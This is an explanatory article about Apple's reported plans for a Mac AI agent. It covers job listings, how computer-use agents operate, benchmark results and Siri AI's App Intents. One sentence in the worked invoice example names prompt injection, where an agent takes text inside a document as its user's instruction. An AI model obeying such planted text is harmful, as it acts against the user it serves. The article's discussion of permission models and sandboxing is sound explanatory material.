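# Apple's AI agent for the Mac

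## What was reported in November 2026

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Apple was hiring engineers to build an AI agent, a program that would browse the web, work in apps, run commands and write code on a person's behalf. The work was at an early stage, Bloomberg wrote, and Apple had considered releasing the agent as soon as the end of 2027. Apple has not announced such a product, and a spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

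The public evidence is mostly a job advertisement on Apple's website and reporting by Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg and does not name his sources for the plans. The advertisement describes what Apple wants to build, but only Gurman's reporting gives a date.

### Agents, tools and subagents

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by choosing and taking actions itself, with little further instruction. If someone wanted to move a dentist's appointment to a day without meetings, a chatbot could explain how, but an agent would look through the calendar for a free day, open the dentist's booking page and change the appointment. It would check the result of each action before choosing the next. The industry calls software that works this way "agentic."

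Agents act through what engineers call tools. A computer-use agent operates a computer through the screen, pointer and keyboard, as a person does. Other tools don't use the screen. An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. For example, a calendar app can request tomorrow's forecast from a weather service and receive a number without loading a web page. A command line takes typed instructions instead of clicks, so a single line can rename a thousand photographs. Mac users reach it through an app called Terminal.

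An agent can also hand part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. For a holiday booking, one subagent might search for flights while another reads old receipts to find out which hotels the traveller liked. The main agent would then combine the results.

In November 2026, Apple's newest software features related to agents, including new warnings in macOS 27.3 about other companies' agents, existed only in beta. Companies release beta software for testing and can still change or drop anything in it before the general release.

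### Two Bloomberg reports, eleven days apart

In his newsletter of 8 November, Gurman wrote that Apple was exploring how to turn Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant in its 2026 operating systems, into an agent. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) summarised the idea as an assistant that takes on ongoing jobs, remembers the goal and keeps working towards it without a new command for every step. The site's examples were tracking a refund, watching a project for updates and putting together a weekly summary. It does not attribute these examples to Gurman, so they may be its own. Levytam's *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027* (2026) described the same change as a Siri that keeps working on tasks between conversations.

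According to both summaries, this shift could start in 2027, and MacDailyNews called the plans exploratory. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026), published the same day as the newsletter, reported that developers with the iOS 27.3 beta could already have Siri handle some tasks, and that Siri would get more control over Apple's own apps in the spring.

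Bloomberg's second report, of 19 November, quoted at length from one of the job listings Apple had added to its website that week. The Straits Times reprinted the article in full as *Apple is working on AI agent for device control, apps, browsing* (2026). The listing, which is the main document in the story, is on Apple's jobs site as role 200695488-0836, so other journalists could consult it without relying on Bloomberg. Snell (2026), in *Apple staffing up AI agent developers*, linked to it on the evening of Bloomberg's report. Taniguchi (2026), in the Japanese article *アップル、新たな独自AIエージェントを開発？*, also links to Apple's page and dates the posting to 18 November. Bloomberg wrote of "listings" in the plural but described only one in any detail.

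The two reports stress different abilities. The newsletter describes an assistant that can hold a goal for days, while the listing is about the range of things an agent can operate. An assistant could have either ability without the other. A program that checks every morning whether a refund has arrived has to keep running for days, but it needs access to only one inbox. Fixing a spreadsheet, looking up a missing figure online and running a script on the result takes several tools and perhaps ten minutes. Bloomberg treats the two as one effort, and wrote on 19 November that the listings were fresh evidence for the plans it had reported earlier in the month.

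### The senior engineering manager listing

Apple is looking for a senior engineering manager to work on what Bloomberg describes as a proactive, agentic AI assistant. Apple asks applicants to imagine an agent that can use "a computer the way a capable person does" by browsing the web, working across apps, running commands, writing and debugging code, and calling services.

A browser gives an agent access to anything that has a website, and apps give it access to a person's documents and messages. It can use commands to sort or move files in bulk, and code to do jobs that no app does. Calling an outside service, normally through an API, returns an exact answer, so the agent doesn't have to read it off a screen and risk a mistake. The listing's justification for combining these is that people already move between a browser, a document, a terminal, an editor and a service when they work.

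Apple also wants the agent to choose "the right tool for each step". If a user wants last year's train fares added up, for example, the agent could open the mail app and read the receipts on the screen one by one. It could also fetch the messages through an API and write a few lines of code to add the fares, which would be faster and leave fewer chances to misread a number. If some of the receipts were on a railway's website with no API, the agent would have to click through the pages. Much of the difficulty in building such a system is in making this choice well, because working through the screen can be slow, and a script based on a wrong guess about the data can give wrong results.

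For longer jobs, Apple describes agents that "plan and carry out multistep tasks" and "coordinate specialized subagents along the way". "Specialized" suggests that each subagent handles one kind of work, such as code or the web, but Bloomberg quotes nothing more specific.

The listing also mentions "general-purpose computer-use agents". The term "general-purpose" matters because such an agent uses the same buttons and menus as a person, so it could in principle work in an app whose maker has done nothing to support it, rather than being limited to actions that app makers have declared in advance. Bloomberg took this passage as a strong indication that Apple's system would navigate the interfaces of the company's operating systems on its own, and compared it with the technology that lets ChatGPT and Muse, Meta's agent, control a Mac.

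The listing says the agent will do all this "privately and with the polish people expect from Apple", but the passages Bloomberg quotes don't explain how it will protect privacy. Taniguchi sees a difficulty here, because Apple has long used privacy as a selling point and a more capable agent has to handle more of a person's mail, messages, files and accounts. Another Apple advertisement, *Senior Software Engineering Manager, Agentic Infrastructure*, lists experience with Private Cloud Compute as useful for the job. This is Apple's server system for AI requests, designed so that user data is not kept or visible to Apple. Some of the agent's processing might happen there, but the evidence is weak because the advertisement is for a different role and mentions the system only as desirable experience.

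Apple is more concrete about safety. It writes that agents able to run code, use credentials and act for a user need "strong permission models, sandboxing and transparency". Credentials are passwords and other proofs of identity, and an agent that holds them can do whatever their owner can, including spend money. A permission model sets out what the agent may access and when it must stop and ask. Transparency means that the user can see what the agent is doing and has done. Bloomberg explains sandboxing as a way for engineers to test software without letting it escape into the rest of the system. Apple is writing about agents that act for users, so it more likely means sandboxing in the wider sense of an enforced limit on the files, network connections and system functions that a program can reach in everyday use. Washenko (2026), in *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its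 own AI agent*, also quotes the phrase "capable, reliable and safe", which describes how the tools should be. These statements describe what Apple wants from a future design and are not evidence that the safeguards exist yet.

Apple says little about the people involved. It already has a team building the "foundation for that future" and wants the new manager to "make it real". The page's address on Apple's site ends with the words "agentic AI proactive". Bloomberg reads "proactive" as a description of the assistant, but the word order would also fit the name of a group within Apple that the manager would join. The quoted text is not enough to tell which reading is correct.

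### The Mac, and Siri

Several details point to the Mac. Apple mentions a terminal, commands and debugging code, which all belong to desktop computing. An iPhone doesn't come with a command line. Apple's listing also uses the word "computer", and Bloomberg compares the agent with others that control Macs.

None of this confines the project to the Mac. No quoted sentence from the listing mentions the Mac, and Bloomberg's paraphrase refers to an agent navigating "devices" and to Apple's operating systems in the plural. The terminal doesn't prove that the software would run on a Mac either, because an agent could run its commands on a server while the user holds a phone. Among Apple's earlier advertisements for related work, one from May mentions only iOS, the iPhone's operating system, while several others cover more than one kind of Apple device. The tools suggest that the Mac is the most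 likely place for all these abilities to appear together, because it is the Apple device on which a person can already do everything in the list.

It is also unclear whether the agent would be a separate product or a new form of Siri. The newsletter of 8 November was explicitly about changing Siri. The report of 19 November calls the project a "service" and an AI agent "offering", and none of the passages it quotes from the listing mentions Siri. Bloomberg writes in that report that Apple is still far from a full-fledged agent, but has taken steps to connect Siri more deeply with other companies' apps so that it could book a car or a restaurant table. Even with those changes, according to Bloomberg, Siri falls short of an agent that carries out complex tasks across several apps in the background.

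That contrast could mean two products, or one product at two stages. The second reading has somewhat more support, since the only report that names a product that would include the agent names Siri, and Bloomberg presents the listings as support for that earlier report. Apple could also build one underlying system and use it in several places, with Siri as the part most people talk to and a separate tool for programmers. A team working on a "foundation" would fit all three possibilities equally well.

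### Apple's agent hiring since May

Apple seems to have had a team in place before November, though that month's coverage could give the impression that it is only now assembling one. The listing refers to an existing team, and advertisements from earlier in 2026, which the AnitaB.org job board copied from Apple, are further evidence. Taniguchi comes close to assuming that Apple is only now starting, supposing that if it is to develop a new agent from here, the agent will take several years to appear.

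The first is Apple's *Software Engineering Manager* (2026), a job advertisement posted on 15 May for a group called Apple OS Agentic Infrastructure. The manager would work within Special Projects and "build and lead" a team of engineers, so at least one of Apple's agent groups was still taking shape in May. The work was to span "a large variety of iOS apps and frameworks", and Apple required experience of iOS development. The advertisement doesn't mention the Mac or a terminal. Apart from the word "agentic" in the title, it refers only to new experiences with generative AI, which could include the Siri features that Apple was testing by November.

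Two months later, on 12 July, Apple posted a job advertisement, *Senior Swift Software Engineer* (2026), for a team named Agentic OS Experiences. (Swift is Apple's programming language.) Apple describes a small, existing team and calls the job "0-to-1 work", from an idea on a whiteboard to software on real devices. The engineer might design new iOS interactions, "agentic systems that orchestrate tools under the hood", or both. The second task is close to what the November listing describes. Apple welcomes deep experience with either iOS or macOS, and tells applicants that it can't say much about what it is building. Another Apple advertisement, *Tools and Automation Engineer*, seeks a tester for the same team, ideally one who has already tested agents. Teams tend to hire testers once they have something to test, but this advertisement is undated, so it doesn't show how far the work had got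 by any particular month.

Apple's *Senior Software Engineer, Computer Use & Automation* (2026), posted on 11 August, is the job advertisement most closely related to computer use. The engineer would "ship automation and computer use APIs across Apple's platforms", and the work includes making the code that inspects and operates an app's interface more dependable. A computer-use agent needs this ability to find a button, press it and learn what happened. But the job is in Tools and Frameworks, a group that makes software for developers inside and outside Apple, and much of the description is about testing. For example, a developer can have an agent click through a new version of an app overnight to check that it still works. Apple could later build a consumer agent on the same interfaces, and would then have good reason to make them reliable first, but the advertisement does not mention any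 plan to build one.

Siri's organisation was also recruiting. Apple's *Sr Manager, Siri Agentic Evaluation* (2026), posted on 7 August for a job in Cambridge, England, is about measuring Siri's quality and lists users on the Mac, iPhone, iPad, watch and headset. Another undated advertisement, Apple's *Senior Engineering Manager, Agentic AI & Intelligent Reasoning*, is for someone to lead an engineering organisation within the group that supplies the intelligence behind Siri, Safari and Spotlight, the Mac's search tool. Its work includes systems that plan and reason over many steps.

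Apple was advertising for work on agents by May, and by July it had a small team making prototypes. It may still have begun recruiting for this particular agent in November, because none of the earlier advertisements describes an agent with the full range of tools in that month's listing for a senior manager, and nothing in them connects the earlier groups to that job. Apple may have brought scattered work together under one plan in the autumn, or it may have several teams using the same fashionable term for different products. Posting dates are also a poor guide to when work began, because companies advertise to replace people who leave as well as to start something new.

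### The date, and what commentators made of the listing

The job listing is the strongest evidence because in it Apple publicly describes its own intentions. However, Apple wrote it to attract a manager with other offers, which is a reason to describe the project at its most ambitious, and the listing does not commit the company to releasing anything. It supports the statement that Apple is working towards such an agent, but does not show how much of the agent already runs.

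It gives no schedule either, as Taniguchi notes. The date comes from Bloomberg alone, and The Straits Times cites no person or document in the sentence that gives it. Gurman presumably got it from people who know Apple's plans, and outsiders can't check what they told him. Bloomberg writes only that Apple has "eyed" introducing the service "as soon as" the end of 2027, so that is the earliest date under consideration, and the service could arrive much later.

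*Gurman* (Charlton, 2026), a MacRumors summary of the 22 November newsletter, reports that Apple's recent layoffs in the Siri group affected people who worked on its older infrastructure, not those working on the newer AI systems. This is consistent with Apple shifting its effort towards the kind of work it is advertising. However, the newsletter also reported that employees had yet to notice a major difference in how Apple operates, despite a push to speed up development, which gives some reason to expect delay.

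Commentators interpreted the listing but added no new facts about the project. Snell took it, together with Siri AI's wider access to apps, as further evidence that Apple is trying to move faster on its built-in AI features. That is reasonable, though a job advertisement is better evidence of intent than of speed. Washenko wrote in an Engadget headline that the posting "seemingly" confirms Apple's work on an agent. "Seemingly" is about right if the claim is that there will be a product, but too cautious if the claim is only that Apple is working on one, because Apple describes that work in its own words. Taniguchi's guess of several years conflicts with Bloomberg's earliest date, which is about thirteen months after the listing appeared. The guess depends on Apple starting from scratch, which the earlier hiring makes doubtful. Bloomberg's date is therefore the better guide to the soonest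 Apple might release an agent, though neither estimate helps much in predicting when it probably will.

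## How an agent sees and operates a Mac

Apple has not published a design for its agent, so the evidence on how it might work comes from existing computer-use agents, several of which run on the Mac. Apple may build something different, but in its listing it asks for an agent that picks the right tool for each step, as some newer systems already do.

### The working loop

A computer-use agent has two main parts. An AI model receives text and pictures and replies with the next action. An ordinary program, called the harness, performs that action on the computer and returns the result to the model. If the model replies with a click 640 pixels from the left of the screen and 212 from the top, the harness moves the pointer there and clicks.

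The model starts with the user's goal and some information about the state of the computer, such as a picture of the screen or a list of open windows. It chooses an action, the harness carries it out, and the model checks the result before choosing again. It may go on to the next step, look more closely, try another method, or stop if the job is done. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), a Microsoft Research paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent can use different methods for looking and acting. For example, it might find a date field in a screenshot and then fill it in by sending the app a direct request.

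An agent spends little of its time clicking. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents on short desktop tasks, calls to the model for planning and reviewing results took 75% to 94% of the total time, and they got slower as a task went on. Agents can save time by requesting several actions at once. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of long everyday and professional tasks. The agent used about 190 turns per task when it took one action per turn, and about 103 when it could batch them. It also completed slightly more tasks with batching, 20.6% compared with 18.5%.

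An early action in a batch can change something that a later one depends on. For example, a click may open a dialog box over the button that the agent meant to press next. Wang and colleagues' system lets the agent include waits in a batch, so that it can tick a checkbox and continue only once the box shows a tick. If the tick never appears, the batch stops and the model receives a report of how far it got.

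Checking an action takes more than confirming that the computer delivered a click, because the click may not have had the intended effect. A Send button may respond normally while the message sits in the outbox because there is no network connection. A careful agent looks for the effect it wanted, in this case a copy of the message in the Sent mailbox.

### Screenshots and the accessibility interface

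A screenshot shows the model what a person at the desk would see. The model identifies the button it needs and estimates its position on the screen. Screenshots work in almost any app, and they are the only way to judge things like whether a chart's labels overlap. But they leave out whatever is below the edge of a scrolling window or behind another window. The model can also misread small text or click slightly off target, and a screenshot goes out of date as soon as something moves.

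The other way for an agent to see an app is through the accessibility interface, which Apple made for assistive technology such as VoiceOver, the Mac's screen reader. The agent receives a tree of the app's controls, in which a window might contain a toolbar that contains a button. Each entry can have a role, a name, a value, a state and a list of operations it supports. The agent can therefore find the Send button by name and check whether it is available, without having to locate it in an image of the screen. macOS requires the user's permission before an app can use this interface or record the screen.

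The tree depends on the information each app supplies, and Wang and colleagues list several gaps. Content that an app draws in its own way, such as a design canvas, may have no entries. Long lists may include only the rows the app has drawn so far, so an agent reading a mailbox of 3,000 messages could receive 20 of them and wrongly conclude that it has seen them all. Several controls can share a name, and an app can replace a button with an identical one while the agent is deciding what to do.

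Their system guards against acting on old information. Before it uses a control from the tree, it checks that the same control still exists, and it does not substitute another with a similar name. Before it clicks at a position taken from a screenshot, it checks that the windows are still arranged as they were in that screenshot. If they aren't, it blocks the click and gives the model a new screenshot.

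To measure what each way of seeing contributes, Wang and colleagues removed each in turn from an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on short Linux tasks. Without the accessibility tree, the agent's score fell from 65.6% to 62.8% and it needed about 16% more steps. Without screenshots and the pointer, its score stayed about the same but it needed 12% more steps. The tree therefore helped that model more than screenshots and the pointer did, though this doesn't hold for every model. Given both, Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94% of its calls to these tools and scored 71.6%. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a revised set of short tasks, Claude Fable 5 reaches 86.0% with neither the tree nor code. A strong model can evidently manage short tasks with the screen alone, and the tree's more general benefit is that it saves work.

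In its August advertisement for a computer-use engineer, Apple also asks for more reliable communication between separate programs. An agent depends on that communication to read another app's controls, so a slow or unresponsive app can leave the agent without the information it requested.

### The routes of action

An agent can operate the widest range of apps with the pointer and keyboard, since most Mac apps are built for them. It can also act through the accessibility interface, for example to press a button without moving the pointer.

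Apple events are messages that one Mac app sends to another to request data or an action. People usually write them in AppleScript, a scripting language that reads a little like English. A short script can ask Mail for the sender and date of every message in a folder, which would take a lot of scrolling on screen. The app has to support such requests, and its commands can change. When Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) adapted 63 tasks from an older set of Mac tests for *MacAgentBench*, they had to rewrite the scoring scripts because a new version of macOS had changed both the AppleScript commands and the structure of app windows.

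The command line is best for bulk work on files. But it normally can't read an unsaved document in an app's window, and a mistake in one command can damage thousands of files.

A browser gives the agent access to websites, where it can often read a page's underlying structure as well as see how the page looks. Browser Use, which makes a browser tool for agents, tested Claude Fable 5 on 100 web tasks. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that the model completed 80% of them for $580.87, or almost $6 a task. Live websites are awkward to automate because they change their layout and block visitors that look like bots. XLANG Lab avoided these problems by building its own copies of email, banking and chat sites for its tests, so an agent may do better in them than on the open web.

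An agent can skip the page by calling a service's API directly, but only if the service offers one and the user has given the agent access. Apple's App Intents framework, which lets apps declare actions for Siri, offers a similar shortcut inside apps.

| Route | Speed | Reliability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer and keyboard | Slow; the agent often needs a new screenshot after each action | Prone to misread text and misplaced clicks | Almost anything on the screen |
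| Accessibility interface | Faster; one call can operate several controls | Good if the app describes its controls properly | Apps that expose their controls |
| Apple events and scripts | Fast; one request can cover many items | Exact, until an update changes the commands | Apps that support scripting |
| Command line | Fastest for bulk work on files | Repeatable, but mistakes can be large | Files and command-line tools |
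| Browser | Moderate; pages take time to load | Varies with the site | Websites the user can open |
| Direct API call | Fast | Exact and usually documented | Services that offer an API and grant access |

Fu and colleagues compared some of these routes on a Mac. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of their tasks in an average of 27 steps using only screenshots, pointer and keyboard. It solved 73.7% in an average of about nine steps when run in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can also use AppleScript and the command line.

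### Choosing a route, and when subagents help

In many current systems, the model decides which route to use. The choice should depend on whether the app supports a direct request, how many items there are and how easily the agent can check the result. Using the screen is fine for a single click on an unfamiliar settings page, but a script is better for 200 dates in a table, provided the agent first looks at a few rows to learn how the dates are written.

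Wang and colleagues found that, with the same tools, GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80% of its recorded desktop calls and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51%, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen more often than the tree. Some models combined the two within a task by looking at screenshots and then acting through the tree.

XLANG Lab found that switching back and forth between methods without settling on one was associated with failure. MiniMax M3, the model that did this most, scored zero on 45% of its tasks. But it was also a weaker model overall, and the analysis covers one run per model, so the switching may result from not knowing how to do the task.

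Written instructions improve the choice. Developers call a reusable set of instructions a skill, and it might explain how to read a calendar by script or which tool to try first. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a skill for their tools, the share of accessibility and screen requests that the system rejected as malformed fell from 17.4% to 1.4%.

Skills also account for most of OpenClaw's lead on the Mac. Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw solved 89.4% of the tasks that OpenClaw's ready-made skills covered and 45.6% of those they didn't. GPT-5.4 solved fewer of the uncovered tasks in OpenClaw (33.8%) than with the screen alone (45.6%). Extra ways to operate the Mac help only if the model knows how to use them. Apple knows its own apps well and could write good skills for them, but an agent meant to work everywhere will also have to use apps that have no ready-made skills.

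Subagents are another way to divide the work. Wang and colleagues describe one earlier system, CoAct-1, in which a coordinating agent hands tasks to a subagent that writes code or to one that operates the screen. Another, StateAct, reads data directly from programs where it can and passes visual work to a subagent. Subagents are useful for self-contained parts of a job. One can work through forty web pages and return a single answer, for example, so the main agent has less to keep track of. Several can also work at the same time. But each handover can lose a detail, such as the user's request to leave out one supplier.

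The evidence for having several agents work together on the Mac is mixed. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the multi-agent system AgentS3 raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 39.2% to 66.9%. It raised GPT-5.4's score only from 58.4% to 58.9%, at nearly twice the cost per task.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a small business owner asks an agent to put October's supplier invoices into a spreadsheet and email the total to an accountant.

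The agent first finds the spreadsheet and reads its column headings. It then sends Mail a scripted request for October's messages with attachments. It reads all the subject lines and picks out ten messages, because a search for "invoice" would miss a supplier who writes "statement". It saves the attachments to a folder and runs a command that extracts their text. One file is a photograph of a paper invoice and has no text to extract, so the model has to read the picture. An eleventh supplier has sent only a link, and the agent opens it in the browser to download the file.

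Two of the eleven documents are the same invoice, because a supplier sent a reminder. The agent compares the invoice numbers, drops the duplicate and writes ten rows into the spreadsheet with one script. It reads the cells back and checks that they add up to the total from the documents. It then uses a screenshot to look for errors that would not change the total, such as supplier names in the date column.

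Finally, it drafts the email and compares the accountant's address with earlier messages. This is a good place to stop and ask for approval, because the owner may not be able to recall a sent message. After sending, the agent checks the Sent mailbox.

The whole job might take 40 actions, or far more if the agent opened every message and typed every cell by hand. Subagents would add little for eleven documents. For 500, each subagent could read some of them and return its rows in the same format, but the main agent would still have to check for duplicates, because two copies of an invoice might go to different subagents.

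Real tasks can be messier. In one of XLANG Lab's tests, an agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the correct amounts among untidy receipts and matching them to bank records. A new email can arrive partway through and change the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency. The agents in these tests often missed information that arrived midway, or guessed when they should have asked. The business owner's agent could fail in the same way if a supplier sent a corrected invoice after it had finished reading the mailbox. The agent could also mistake text in an invoice for an instruction from its user, a problem known as prompt injection.

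### How errors compound

A small error rate becomes a large one over many steps. If the agent gets each action right 98% of the time, the errors are independent and any error ruins the job, then its chance of completing 40 actions is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors. Each action then leaves a lasting error only 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 of the time, and the chance of success is

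0.996⁴⁰ ≈ 0.85, or about 85%.

Without repairs, the agent would need to get 99.6% of its actions right to do as well. Taking fewer actions also helps. If each action has a 98% chance of being right, a ten-action task succeeds about 82% of the time without repairs. This is one reason to prefer a script to a long series of clicks, although a script does more than a single click and so may be more likely to contain a mistake.

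The effect is severe on longer jobs. In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when taking one action at a time. An agent that got 98% of its actions right and never corrected its mistakes would complete a task of that length about once in 600 attempts. Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of the tasks, which under the same simple assumptions corresponds to about one uncorrected error every 160 actions.

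The independence assumption is the easiest to test. In OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of Mac tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved about 30% of the tasks on all four attempts and over 99% at least once. Fu and colleagues found that it solved 58.6% on all four and 85.2% at least once. The agent was consistently good at some tasks and bad at others, so trying again helps less than the formula implies. A user who gives an agent the same kind of job every week could see results well above or below the average.

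Errors within a task are linked as well. If the agent wrongly assumes at the start that all the invoice amounts include tax, every row will be wrong, even if it carries out each later step perfectly. In other cases the calculation overstates the chance of failure, because some mistakes, such as a formatting error, don't ruin the job.

The 80% repair rate is also an assumption, and it ignores the extra actions that repairs take, which can introduce new errors. Some mistakes, such as an email to the wrong person, can't be undone. XLANG Lab found that recovery and repair made up less than 7% of what agents did, though this doesn't measure the proportion of errors they fixed. It also found that agents often skipped the checks that would have revealed a mistake. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that would take more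 than 163 minutes.

### Benchmark results in 2026

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The best-known benchmark for computer use is *OSWorld*, which has 369 tasks that each take a person about two minutes. A program checks the final state of the computer to decide whether the agent completed the task. On the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, the usual human baseline is 72.4% (gentic.news). Several AI developers now report scores above the human level (*cua-speedrun*, 2026).

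OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. According to Epoch AI, a research group, binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. An agent that enters nine invoices correctly and omits the tenth would earn partial credit but would not complete the task.

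Among Mac benchmarks, macOSWorld has 202 tasks and the newer MacAgentBench has 676 across 25 apps, but Fu and colleagues reached 676 by making four versions of each of 169 tasks. They score with fixed rules, and their main results compare agents with one another, not with people. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a later result for a model that used only screenshots, pointer and keyboard on 30 physical Mac minis. The latest score for OSWorld 2.0 comes from Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results.

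| Benchmark | System | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yutori |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5, screen only | 86.0% | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.1, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% complete, 77.9% partial | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 with hybrid tools | 35.2% complete, 72.1% partial | Wang and colleagues |
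| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra with hybrid tools | 32.4% complete, 72.4% partial | Wang and colleagues |
| MacAgentBench | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 73.7% | Fu and colleagues |
| MacAgentBench | Qwen-CUA, screen only | 69.2% | *Qwen-CUA* |

Agents have improved quickly at long tasks. The best model in XLANG Lab's first results, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, and by the autumn the leading scores were between 35% and 42%. The top score isn't strictly comparable with the others because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading. Agents still leave more than half the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 unfinished, though they pass about three quarters of the checkpoints. For a user, this may mean a spreadsheet that looks complete but contains an error.

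Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation on part of OSWorld 2.0, with a partial score of 72.6%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Both times are below the human median for the full set, but the people in that comparison finished the work.

The Mac results are harder to compare with one another. Qwen-CUA came close to OpenClaw's score without scripts or commands, which again suggests that a well-trained model can achieve a lot using only the screen. It scored 58.6% on tasks that involved several apps, the kind Apple's listing emphasises. Its overall score is slightly too low because the official scoring program gave zero to all 12 of its clock tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested their hybrid tools with GPT-5.4 on 28 of the Mac tasks. They solved 25, and a rival set of tools solved 24.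 The one-task difference means little, but their version cost about half as much to run.

Most of these scores belong to models that already have successors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and in the company's launch figures it scored 51.4% on a business automation test, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

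## What Siri AI does with apps today, and what an agent would add

Siri AI calls the actions that apps declare through Apple's App Intents framework, whereas a computer-use agent clicks through an app's windows. Calling these actions is the only supported way for Siri to act in another company's app, according to the developer newsletter *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* (2026). An Apple agent could use the same actions, so they are a guide to how much of the agent Apple has already built.

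### How App Intents works

Apple's overview *App Intents* and its longer guide *Getting started with the App Intents framework* both use a music app as an example. The developer first declares an action, which Apple calls an app intent, with a title, a list of the inputs it needs and the code that performs it. Apple advises developers to make one action for playing music, with an input for the song or album, instead of a separate action for each.

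The developer also describes the app's content. Each song becomes an app entity, a lightweight record with a unique identifier and a few properties. The app supplies a query, a search function that can find a song by its identifier or a value such as its name.

When the developer compiles the app's source code into a program, the compiler also generates the information Siri needs to discover these actions and types. The app can add its songs to Spotlight's index so that the system can find them.

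When a user asks for an album by name, Siri matches the request to the action for playing music, uses the app's query to find the album, and passes the album to the app as input. The app runs its own code, often in the background, and returns a result or an error. It can also return a small panel for Siri to display, for example to ask for confirmation. If the app has labelled the song on the screen with its entity, the user can say "play this song".

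Siri uses apps through something close to an API call. It sends the name of an action and its inputs, so it doesn't have to find a button, such as Play, on the screen.

### Siri AI in the released systems

Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI in June as an assistant that could search a person's messages, emails and photos and take actions in apps. It could find a restaurant a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. A MacRumors guide from the same month gives examples of actions, such as writing a quick reply to an email or sending someone all of the day's photos. Siri AI can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen.

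Reviewers who tried the summer betas liked Siri AI's search best. In Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, the reviewer typed the name of a television series and got the episode they had most recently watched in the Crunchyroll app. But Siri AI could take several days to index a phone, and it found delivery updates only when the reviewer used Apple's Mail app instead of Gmail. After a month with the beta, Viticci (2026) called Siri AI "a much better Siri" in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*.

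Other companies' apps had a smaller role. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* reported that in the third iOS 27 beta, Siri could ask permission to use an app called Tessie, then read a Tesla's remaining battery charge from it. Tesla's own app didn't appear to support this. Reading a battery level is much simpler than changing something in an app.

The main restriction was on the kinds of action Siri AI could take. Apple provides templates, called schemas, for common actions in areas such as email and music. *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) reports that Siri AI worked with only a limited set of these areas at launch. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, one developer wanted users to be able to set the bass on a bedroom speaker to 4, but found no schema for this. Another,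 in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, found Apple's documentation ambiguous and sometimes contradictory about whether Siri AI would accept actions that developers had designed themselves. Developers could still attach fixed spoken phrases to an action, but this did not let users make the request in their own words.

### What the 27.3 betas add

On 3 November 2026, Apple removed that restriction for developers testing the 27.3 systems. Siri AI can now call any action an app declares and find any content the app has added to Spotlight's index. Apple's examples include checking a delivery, placing an order and booking a reservation.

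A restaurant app, for instance, could declare a booking action with inputs for the date, the time and the number of guests. Siri AI would take these from the user's request, and the app would make the booking. Often the user doesn't have to name the app. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes a 9to5Mac example in which a user with a ride in progress asks Siri to change the address, and Siri identifies the ride-sharing app from the live status display on the phone.

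For requests that need several actions, developers can add skills to their apps as text files. In a skill, they can explain which action to use for each step, what order to follow and what to avoid. In Apple's example, a user asks Siri to send their favourite sneakers to their partner in a messaging app. Siri finds the sneakers in a shopping app, works out who the partner is, finds that person in Contacts and sends the details through the messaging app.

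Viticci looked at the beta's code, where Apple calls Siri AI's harness an "agentic planner". The planner starts with only the names and descriptions of the available skills. It loads a skill's full instructions when a request needs them, and then receives either a result or a follow-up question. Apple included three skills of its own in the first beta, one of them for selecting and editing text in Notes.

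Viticci also noticed Terminal commands in Apple's instructions for managing files. Apple mentions these familiar commands only as comparisons, to explain its own tools to the model, so they aren't evidence that Siri AI can use a command line.

Apple has begun adding the new abilities to its own apps too, including Mail, Calendar, Finder and Safari. A user can ask Siri to archive files they haven't opened for more than a year. Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) calls the additions to Safari major.

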